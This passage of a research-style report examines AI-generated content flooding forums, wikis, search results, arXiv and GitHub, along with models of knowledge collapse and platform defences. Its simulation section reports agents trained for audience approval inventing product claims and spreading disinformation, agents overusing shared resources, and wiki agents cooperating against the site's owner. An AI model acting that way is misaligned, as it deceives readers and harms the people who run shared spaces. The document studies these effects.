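The Google figure fits this. The detector used in Graphite's 2025 work wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-written. If it did the same with search results, the true share of AI pages there would be nearer 10% than 14%, far below the share among new articles. Google has fought pages made only for ranking since marketers began stuffing them with keywords, and it has a policy against mass-produced content. So the advantage AI pages had in the laboratory does not appear in the one measurement of a real search engine, though that measurement is from 2025.

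AI answers may be more exposed to AI-written text. Graphite found that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were AI-written, and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions in the study compared products, businesses or places, which marketers often target. For advice questions, the June share was 27.5%. However, Graphite also says in its report on new articles, citing its earlier study, that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Either ChatGPT's sources changed a great deal in a short time or the two studies used very different questions.

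Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is an encyclopedia written and edited by an AI model. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Grokipedia appeared not to have updated any articles between 24 April and late August 2026, while more than 13,000 suggested corrections waited for review. An outside analysis had found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Someone reading an answer that cited Grokipedia would have no sign that corrections to the encyclopedia had stopped.

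### What if people stop contributing?

The retrieval loop would matter less if people kept adding new material. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model of why they might stop.

In the model, a person needs both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the situation to do a task well. A programmer, for example, has to know how a language works and what is wrong with a particular program. Working on the problem teaches the programmer about that program and, as a by-product, adds a little to what everyone knows, perhaps through a public answer. An AI agent supplies the specific knowledge directly.

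Let $X$ measure how precise the community's general knowledge is and $Y$ how precise one person's specific knowledge is. If everyone makes effort $e$, then

$$Y = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A, \qquad \frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + \lambda_G I e} + \Sigma^2.$$

Here $\sigma^{-2}$ is how much a person knows about the situation beforehand, $\tau_A$ is the accuracy of the agent's advice, and $I$ is the number of people who pool their knowledge. The two $\lambda$s set how much is learned from effort, and $\Sigma^2$ sets how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete.

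Better advice raises $Y$, so people gain less from further effort and put in less, which reduces general knowledge. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so the decline makes effort even less worthwhile. Everyone ignores the loss to others because each person's contribution to the common stock is tiny. The posting contest has the same externality, but here the harm comes from what people no longer post.

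Whether general knowledge disappears altogether depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. Effort $e$ lowers a person's payoff by $e^\alpha/\alpha$, so effort is more responsive when $\alpha$ is lower. When general knowledge $X$ is small, changes in the world wipe out an amount proportional to $X^2$ each period, and the effort needed to replace it is also proportional to $X^2$. The effort people choose is proportional to $X^{1/(2(\alpha-1))}$. If $X$ halves, a quarter of the earlier effort is enough to keep it steady. People still make half the earlier effort if $\alpha$ is 1.5, so knowledge recovers, but they make only 18% if $\alpha$ is 1.2, so knowledge shrinks further.

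The dividing line is $\alpha = 1.25$. Below it, effort is very sensitive to its private reward, falling by more than 4% when the reward falls by 1%. Even then, a community can stay in a healthy equilibrium if it starts with enough knowledge and the agents' accuracy stays below a certain level. Above that level, the healthy equilibrium no longer exists. More accurate advice can therefore help people at first and harm them later, but pooling knowledge more widely always helps.

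### The evidence from Stack Overflow, and the criticism

The best field evidence for this mechanism is that Stack Overflow lost about a quarter of its activity after ChatGPT's release. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the decline has continued and that activity is back to levels last seen years ago. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research showing that people read and write less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

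Kallel and El Louadi caution that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. A public forum loses it either way, because nobody else can search a private chat, but the difference matters for the model because knowledge that circulates elsewhere hasn't vanished. The count of questions may also overstate how much new knowledge the site lost, if people mainly stopped asking things it had already answered.

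*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) combines both loops in one model, in which people and AI write to an archive and learn from it. When fitted to Wikipedia data from before and after ChatGPT's release, the model indicates that AI additions rose while human contributions fell, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. The model assumes that the accuracy of AI answers equals the archive's quality multiplied by a number below one, so every AI addition lowers the average. But in the retrieval-collapse experiment, the AI pages were more often correct than the pages they came from.

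Kallel and El Louadi raise five objections to the knowledge-collapse model. Its two categories of knowledge are fixed, so it can't account for new skills that people develop by working with AI. It assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures do. It doesn't measure how strongly people's effort responds to AI. Similar alarms about writing and printing proved wrong. The model's proposal to make AI advice deliberately less precise has little chance of being adopted, because no company wants to weaken its own product.

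The objection about effort matters most, because total collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can be held liable for mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a machine gives good advice. Answering strangers' questions on a forum is unpaid and optional, so good AI advice probably reduces effort there much more. Shared spaces that rely on volunteers could lose their contributors even if professional knowledge as a whole doesn't collapse.

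The objection that AI can make its own discoveries is strong against the basic model, but an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues partly answers it. They let AI generate new general knowledge and find that knowledge can still fall to a low level, though not to zero, as long as AI's contribution is an imperfect substitute for human effort. The historical comparison is a weaker objection because, as Kallel and El Louadi themselves note, earlier tools stored or spread the results of thinking, while an agent can do the reasoning.

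The two papers imply different tests for decline. Kallel and El Louadi expect AI advice to get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, because it draws on the same shared stock of knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, the advice stays accurate, but people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. Checking the agents' answers would detect worsening advice but miss this loss of general knowledge.

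## What do simulations of many agents show, and how far do they carry over?

Researchers can run a simulation twice with the same agents and change one thing between runs, which they can rarely do on a live forum. In some simulations, the agents stand in for the people who use a platform, so the results carry over only if the models behave as those people would. In others, they represent AI agents that might post or vote in much the same way on a real site. Applying those results to real sites requires fewer assumptions, but the simulation can still leave out something important, such as moderators.

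### Do agents become less honest when they compete for an audience?

An agent trained only to rank highly may learn to exploit the ranker's weaknesses. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training for an audience's approval has a similar effect. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different biographies, who each read both messages and picked one.

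The researchers then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict each audience member's thoughts. The trained and untrained models competed on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o flagged harmful messages. The table gives the results for text feedback, which won slightly more often on average than the first method. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

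| Task | Model | Gain | Messages flagged, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
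| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harms increased, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But the increases were small in absolute terms, none much more than three percentage points. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose the most in relative terms, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama won more readers while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so a model can become more popular without inventing more facts.

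The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by combining results from different models. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points under the training method in question.

The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. The average gains from text feedback were larger in all three tasks, but election disinformation did not rise on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Misrepresentation and populism rose with both audiences, so those results are more dependable, though populism is the most debatable of the harms.

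People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated gain. This is good evidence that the simulated customers had similar tastes to real ones. It doesn't show that people would keep buying from a seller who misled them, because nobody in the experiment received a product and found that it wasn't silicone.

*Moloch's Bargain* also involves less competition than its title suggests. Each model learned from an audience's choice between two of its own messages, and no rival adapted to it. The study is therefore evidence about what an audience rewards, not about how many agents would respond to one another.

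### Will agents overuse a common resource?

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which agents share a stock such as the fish in a lake. Each month every agent decides how much to take, and what remains grows back. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each simulation has five agents, all running on the same model. In 2024 only the most powerful models kept the stock going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between agents was key to success. Another experiment added a sentence to the prompt saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, in case the agents had failed to foresee this.

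A small example shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose the stock is 100 and doubles every month but can't exceed 100. Five agents can take 10 each indefinitely, because the 50 they leave grows back to 100. If one of them takes 20 one month, only 40 remain and grow back to 80, so from then on each agent can take only 8. The greedy agent gained 10 once and loses 2 every month, which cancels the gain after five months. With $n$ agents, this takes $n$ months, so one of 500 agents that doubled what it took for a month would stay ahead for more than 40 years.

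*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, in three games of this general kind. Some agents were "selfish" and others "collective", and the types that earned more spread through the population. This imitates operators who copy whichever agents do best. With four agents in a group, collective agents made up 40% of the final population in a game about contributing to a public good and 56% in one about a common resource. In larger groups, their share fell to 18% and 11%. In the third game, in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a disaster, they were a small minority at both group sizes.

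More capable models may have the foresight that agents in GovSim lacked, but the incentive to overuse shared resources would remain. The 2026 result depends on users choosing which agents to use. Even if every developer could build a cooperative agent, users might switch to one that earned them more.

As with GovSim's lake, each poster on a forum bears only a small part of the harm, but restraint is probably harder on a forum. A poster can't see how many readers are close to leaving or how much others are about to post. GovSim's five agents meet every month and can notice when one of them takes too much. By contrast, most of the accounts behind the pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop had sent only one of them. An agent that ruins a forum can also move to another.

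On the other hand, a forum usually has an owner who can delete posts and ban accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on the posters' restraint. GovSim tests whether agents can govern themselves, so it provides little evidence about what happens when somebody else sets the rules.

### Can a different feed spread attention more evenly?

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users. GPT-4o mini played every user, each with a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could post about a news item, repost something or follow another user. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

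Over five runs, attention became very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80% of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. The network also split by party, with about 92% of connections between users on the same side. This corresponds to an average E–I index of −0.84. The index is the share of connections between groups minus the share within them. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was close to zero in one run.

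The researchers then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a real platform would be likely to adopt.

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on party division |
| Favour posts from the other side | 188 | Little change in anything |
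| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Connections within a party fell to about 87%, but overall inequality rose slightly |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Ordering posts by time had by far the largest effect on inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, because popular posts no longer received extra exposure. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems arise even without recommendation algorithms and may be built into networks that grow through reposting. Their conclusion is convincing for party division, which hardly changed, but less so for inequality, because half of what users saw in the basic version was a selection of popular posts, and removing that selection greatly reduced inequality.

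In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of ways to get users to engage with reliable news. Each of the 13,835 agents saw 40 real Twitter posts at each of 20 steps. In the ordinary feed, news accounted for 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Replacing two posts in each feed with news raised this share to 7.6%, and replacing four raised it to 12.0%. Putting two news posts at the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%.

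The researchers could compare part of this with human behavior. In an earlier field experiment on YouTube, each additional percentage point of news in users' recommendations raised the share of their viewing that was news by 1.36 points. The corresponding figures for the agents' engagement were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. These figures are close, given that watching a video and liking a post are different behaviors.

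However, no comparable human experiment exists for the much larger effect of position, and there is good reason to doubt its size. In the ordinary feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, while a model receives the whole feed as one long prompt, and models are known to treat the start of a long prompt differently from the middle. The simulation can't separate the effect of a high rank from the effect of how GPT-4o mini processes a long prompt. If agents on real sites process feeds in the same way, that would make the top places more valuable to anyone trying to reach those agents.

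### When does a group settle on something its members wouldn't choose?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents agree on a name. They put 24 copies of one model in a group, paired them at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the two letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group. Even so, with three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

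Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference at first. With Llama 3.1 and just two letters, Q and M, an agent picked each about half the time in the first round. After a success it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a failure it nearly always switched. The bias appeared in the third round. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this made M slightly more common, which made it more likely to succeed and therefore more common still. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal the bias.

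The group's size changes the result too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) recorded how four models responded to each of the 1,365 possible memories in the two-word game, then simulated very large groups from those records. In small groups, early luck often decided which word won. As groups grew, luck mattered less and the models' small biases mattered more. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with group size from 63% to 100%. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A developer's test with five agents could therefore give a different result from a test with five thousand.

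These groups had no reason to prefer one word to another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions, where models often do favor one side. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, in groups of 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and stated its own choice. The agents had no memory, and the researchers turned their reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

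Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The probability that an agent chooses A closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\},$$

where $h$ is the model's own leaning towards A and $\beta$ is how strongly it follows the majority. When an agent is undecided, one more percentage point of support for A raises its chance of choosing A by about $\beta$ points.

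Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. If the others are evenly split, an agent picks A 69% of the time, and the group soon settles on A. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with B, the pull of the majority outweighs their own leaning, and the group settles with about 94% supporting B. It can stay there for a very long time. With $\beta = 2$, the group can get stuck on B like this whenever $h$ is below about 0.27, but it can't if $\beta$ is 1 or less.

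By this test, a group could get stuck on the opinion it leans against for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. Simulations that started with a large majority against the group's leaning mostly matched the prediction. For example, Gemma groups that started evenly split always settled on gender self-identification over biological sex classification, but they almost always stayed with biological sex classification if 90% of agents started there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they settled on renewable energy from any starting point.

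De Marzo and colleagues warn that a few hostile agents could push a group across the threshold and then leave. In some cases, fewer than 10% were enough. But in their main illustration, it took 35 agents with fixed opinions to convert 50 ordinary ones, and on the topic of renewable energy, 225 couldn't permanently convert a group. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share needed in the naming game varied even more, from 2% to 67% depending on the model and on which name the group already used, so a forum's owner has no single tipping point to watch for.

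"Misalignment" is also a strong word for some of these results. The paper uses it to mean that a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it would have reached had it started evenly split, whether the topic is tea and coffee or human rights.

### How much depends on the set-up?

Agents in the opinion study had only other agents' opinions to go on, so it isn't surprising that they followed them. Agents follow each other much less when a question has a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated a classic psychology experiment in which a unanimous group gives a wrong answer. Models that could reliably solve the tasks alone went along with the group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in the original study. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), by contrast, found conformity of 80 to 88% when eight models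 learned of a social norm. It made no clear difference whether the norm came from an executive's order or a few people's casual remarks.

A single rate of conformity for "AI agents" would therefore be meaningless. In a shared space, agents are more likely to follow one another on taste, format and custom than on facts they can check. Facts that are hard to check fall between the two, and these are the worrying case.

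*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents followed a given majority less strongly as the group grew. A result from 50 agents that all see one another may therefore overstate how easily thousands would get stuck. On a real site, agents also see only what appears in the feed or comes from their contacts. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a small minority can look like a majority if it posts a great deal.

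Another objection is that the models may be repeating descriptions of such experiments from their training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed models the naming game's instructions and asked what they recognised. The models identified a coordination game, said that it is best to repeat a successful choice and predicted that the players would agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models' answers assumed only one partner. If every pair had kept using the first name it agreed on, the group would have ended up with many different names. Repetition of training data also doesn't explain why different models favour different names, or why a committed minority can overturn an established one.

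The reply is persuasive about which name wins, but it doesn't rule out that the models learned the basic strategy from their training data. That possibility is a serious problem if the simulated agents stand in for people, because the model may be reproducing textbook material instead of reacting as a person would. It matters less if the simulation is meant to predict what agents themselves will do, since agents on real sites were trained on the same textbooks.

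Nearly all of these groups consisted of copies of one model, which removes differences that could stop a group from agreeing. In the word game, for example, groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", and nobody can tell from this what a mixed group would do. Groups of copies resemble some real cases, such as DSEWiki, where the agents all came from one company, but they are much less like Wikipedia or GitHub, where agents from many developers work alongside people.

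The simulations' omissions matter even more for floods. In Larooij and Törnberg's network, one user acts at each step, so making posting easier can't increase the total number of posts. Agents in the Twitter simulation could react to posts but not write new ones. Neither simulation can test the posting contest, in which volume rises as posting gets easier. Users in these simulations also can't leave. Li, Wertz and colleagues dropped 1,165 of their original 15,000 agents for never reacting to anything. That is reasonable in a study of engagement, but on a failing forum the main result is that people stop taking part. None of the simulations has a moderator who removes posts or an operator who switches off an agent that does badly.

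### Do the predictions match what happened on real sites?

Unequal attention is the easiest prediction to check. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network, a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts, and on Moltbook the top tenth received almost 97% of the upvotes. The figures are close, but unequal attention is so common that the match isn't a strong test of the simulation.

DSEWiki is a better test of conformity. When agents there chose between two ways of writing something, their chance of using one form rose by less than one percentage point for each point of that form's share on the page. In the opinion model, a group can get stuck only if the response is steeper than one for one, with $\beta$ above 1. The wiki's agents copied one another, but too weakly to lock in a form that went against their habits, which fits the finding that early leads slowly faded. The comparison is rough,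 since the simulated agents stated opinions and the wiki's agents chose labels while working on a task. On Moltbook, agents' posts didn't become measurably more like the ones they had commented on. Both cases suggest that the simulations overstate conformity among agents that have something else to do.

The agents on DSEWiki cooperated with each other in a way that harmed the owner, which is the opposite of GovSim's prediction that agents fail to cooperate. GovSim couldn't have produced this outcome, because only the agents in its simulation depend on the shared resource.

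No one has yet tested the findings of *Moloch's Bargain* in the field. Moltbook contains many manipulative posts, but researchers don't know which agents, if any, had been trained on an audience's reactions, and an owner can also just tell an agent to write a scam. A proper test would follow the same sellers before and after they began to train their agents on sales, and check the claims in their listings against the products. Marketplaces have the data for this. They also have data on things the simulation left out, such as refunds and complaints, which might make false claims less profitable than they were with simulated customers.

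## Which defences work, and which lead to an arms race?

A forum or wiki usually has to judge a post as it arrives, whereas a marketplace can compare a seller's claims with later refunds and complaints. Forum and wiki operators can try to recognise bad posts, charge for posting, limit how much each person posts, or check who is posting. Trying to recognise bad posts is the most likely to start an arms race, because a poster whose post is blocked can change it and try again.

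### How a filter starts an arms race

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts a day, of which 100 are spam. Its operators notice a feature that many spam posts share, such as a stock phrase, and build a filter that catches 90% of the spam and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest posts. The filter removes 90 spam posts and 45 honest ones, so a third of the posts it removes are honest, even though its error rates seem low.

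The spammers then rewrite their posts without the feature, and the catch rate drops to 50%. The filter still rejects 45 honest posts, because honest people haven't changed how they write, but 50 spam posts now get through instead of 10. The operators can restore the old catch rate by making the filter act on weaker signs, which turn up more often in honest writing. Suppose this raises the share of honest posts rejected to 20%.

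| Stage | Spam removed (of 100) | Honest posts removed (of 900) | Spam that gets through | Honest share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter targets a common feature | 90 | 45 | 10 | 33% |
| Spammers remove the feature | 50 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| The operators tighten the filter | 90 | 180 | 10 | 67% |

Readers now see as much spam as at the start and 135 fewer honest posts a day. The spammers had to do some rewriting, but this costs almost nothing with an agent, so they can do it again. The director of SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, also used the term "arms race" when Cohen asked where the server should draw the line on AI.

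The rarer the spam, the worse the filter's mistakes look. If a share $p$ of posts is spam, and the filter catches a share $s$ of it and wrongly rejects a share $w$ of the rest, then

$$\text{honest share of removals} = \frac{w(1-p)}{w(1-p)+sp}.$$

*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that only around 5% of Reddit content is AI-generated. The detector that Visokay and colleagues used on web pages caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human pages. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 posts were AI-written, the detector would correctly flag about 360 of them and wrongly flag about 430 human posts. Reddit comments are also much shorter than web pages, which usually makes detection harder.

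Anyone can lower a detector's catch rate further by editing the text or asking a model for a different style, and new models keep changing what AI text looks like. Developers could mark their models' output with a hidden statistical pattern, but this would miss text from models whose developers didn't take part.

Judging accounts instead of single posts reduces false accusations. Suppose the filter flags only 50% of spam posts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and its mistakes are independent. If moderators acted when it flagged at least two of an account's last three posts, they would act against half the spam accounts but only 0.7% of the honest ones.

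False flags on one person's posts often aren't independent, because someone whose writing resembles AI text will be flagged repeatedly. Gilbert, who helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, reports that the people accused of using AI there are often English learners or people with disabilities. Judging an account by repeated flags also requires a record of several posts, which most of the accounts behind pull requests labelled as slop don't have.

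### Some signs are costlier to remove than others

English Wikipedia has moved from judging AI-written articles case by case to banning most of them. In August 2025 its editors adopted a rule that allows speedy deletion of suspected AI articles without the usual discussion, during which an article can stay up for a week. Typical evidence includes made-up references and leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". In March 2026 the editors banned using language models to write or rewrite article text. People may still use them to copy-edit their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions.

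Wikipedia has also added software checks. One filter has looked for possible AI text since December 2025, and another for possible AI-sourced citations since September 2026. Later that month, the site's editing tool began warning people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata.

These checks differ in what a poster must do to pass them. Deleting a leftover phrase takes seconds and leaves the article as bad as before, so checking for such phrases invites an arms race. To replace invented references with real ones that support the text, a poster has to check the article, which is what the editors wanted. An agent could instead attach real references that don't support the text, and only a reader who opened them would notice.

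The preprint server arXiv has a similar rule with a harsher penalty. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. This high standard of proof protects honest authors, but people can avoid the penalty by removing these signs before they submit. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

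It isn't known how far Wikipedia's rules have reduced AI writing. Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 involved AI, but that was before the rules, and no comparable later count is available. Speedy deletion saves editors time on the AI articles they find, but Lebleu, the Wikipedia editor who warned about agents editing around the clock, called it a "band-aid".

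A ban on AI contributions tells honest contributors what they may do, but it doesn't make AI text easier to recognise. On 11 November 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 software projects with such bans. Raskin and colleagues found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of pull requests labelled as slop, including 1% where the maintainers had to ask. A ban that relies on disclosure therefore mainly excludes candid people, including some whose work is good. One project in the catalogue, stb, also refuses bug reports that AI has reviewed. If curl had adopted that rule, it would have lost more than a hundred good reports.

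### Could posting cost something?

To contribute to open-source software, people used to have to join a mailing list, learn how the project worked and format their changes correctly. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* notes that this effort favoured people who had engaged with the project, but also kept others out. A fee or a deposit would require money instead of that effort.

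In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle before sending each email. The puzzle would be based on the message, the recipient and the date, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Somebody who sends a few emails would hardly notice the extra work, but a spammer would need a great deal of computing time. Later versions of this idea became known as proof of work.

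The right puzzle length is hard to choose. If each email had required a ten-second puzzle, the Storm network's pharmacy campaign, which sent 348 million emails in 19 days, would have needed about 2,100 computers running nonstop. Storm had tens of thousands of hijacked computers, so the puzzle would barely have slowed it. A ten-minute puzzle would have required about 127,000 computers, but a club that emails a newsletter to 10,000 members would then need 69 days of computing on one machine for each issue.

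In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton used data from a large British internet provider to calculate how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to stop spammers who used hijacked computers. The two answers were similar, and puzzles that hard would have kept a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual volume of email. Liu and Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that senders with good reputations could receive easier puzzles. That would help legitimate newsletters, but the scheme would then depend on reputations, which spammers can steal or build up.

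Agents strengthen the objection in one way, because a user who already pays several cents for an agent to write a post won't be put off by another cent of computing. They also weaken it, because many of today's senders aren't criminals with stolen computers and would have to pay for any puzzle themselves. In the posting contest, the number of promotional posts falls in proportion as the cost per post rises, so even a small fee could remove many of them. But a flat fee also discourages people who answer strangers' questions for free, since their answers bring in no money to cover it.

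A refundable deposit separates the two groups better. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed one for email in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). A software project could ask for $20 with each vulnerability report and keep the money if the report is worthless. A reporter who is right once in 25 times would lose $19.20 per report on average, while one who is right four times in five would lose $4. The project could also pay its reviewers with the forfeited money, which would shift some of the cost of reviewing to the senders.

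Somebody still has to judge each report, and a project that keeps the deposits from rejected reports has a reason to reject good ones. A $20 deposit is also much harder to afford for a student in a poor country than for a company running a thousand agents. For volunteer projects, ID checks and payment systems may take more work than handling the reports they prevent.

### Did arXiv's monthly limit work?

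On 1 October 2026, arXiv began to limit each person to two submissions a month across all subjects, including rejected papers. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time had been in place since 2024 (theHigherGeometer, 2026, on Mastodon). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the new rule as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

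Submissions to arXiv rose again in October, by 4.4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen more without the limit, because October is often a busy month. In 2024, submissions rose by about a sixth, from 20,569 in September to more than 24,000 in October. The same increase in 2026 would have produced about 47,000. But one earlier year is a weak basis for comparison, so October's total doesn't show whether the limit reduced submissions.

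A limit on papers per person would probably also have a modest effect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 papers come from people who submit one each, and the other 100 come from ten people who submit ten each. A limit of two removes 80 papers and leaves 920. If the number of people submitting one paper then grows by 9%, the total is back above 1,000.

The limit could still help in that case. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If the limit stops those papers, moderators may have less work even as total submissions rise. Moderators' hours and authors' delays would therefore measure success better than the monthly total.

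Authors can also get round the limit. It counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) argues that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can do the same, while honest researchers have to wait. Those researchers include a laboratory that finishes three papers at once and a student posting thesis chapters. Most are delayed by only a few weeks, though that can matter before a conference deadline.

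Avasthi would prefer to give faster review to papers that link to their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. The argument is that real research produces these records anyway, while faking them convincingly for many papers would be hard. It may not stay hard, since the false curl report that Stenberg examined already came with invented evidence. The records are most useful as a defence if somebody reruns the code or checks the data, but that brings back the work of checking each paper.

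A limit at one site can also push submissions to other sites. In November 2025, SocArXiv stopped accepting most papers on AI topics for about three months. According to Cohen (2026), one purpose was to encourage people to distribute such papers in other ways. The pause was reasonable for SocArXiv's moderators, but it could have increased the work at other servers.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests

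Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people they have already given access (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Requests from a user's AI agent count towards that user's limit, drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, 2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set one limit for all their projects.

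GitHub has published favourable comments from maintainers but no measurements of the limit's effect. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent program, said the limit had made the team want to review pull requests again. That is a benefit, since many projects' main difficulty is keeping reviewers. In Raskin and colleagues' data, the monthly number of pull requests labelled as slop levelled off between May and July, but this began before the limit took effect and may partly reflect how often maintainers used the label.

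The limit applies only to open requests, so a person can send another as soon as one closes. Rejected slop requests closed after a median of about six hours, so someone limited to one open request could send about four a day. Closing bad requests faster would let the same person send more of them. A monthly quota like arXiv's avoids this problem, though it also restricts people who send good requests.

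Neither kind of limit does much to stop many people from sending one item each. All thirty-nine contributors to Transformers could have stayed within a limit of one. A rule that lets one person claim a task would probably have worked better there. GitHub also acknowledges that per-project limits do nothing to stop someone from opening requests across hundreds of projects, and it is exploring controls that would.

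### Who is behind the account?

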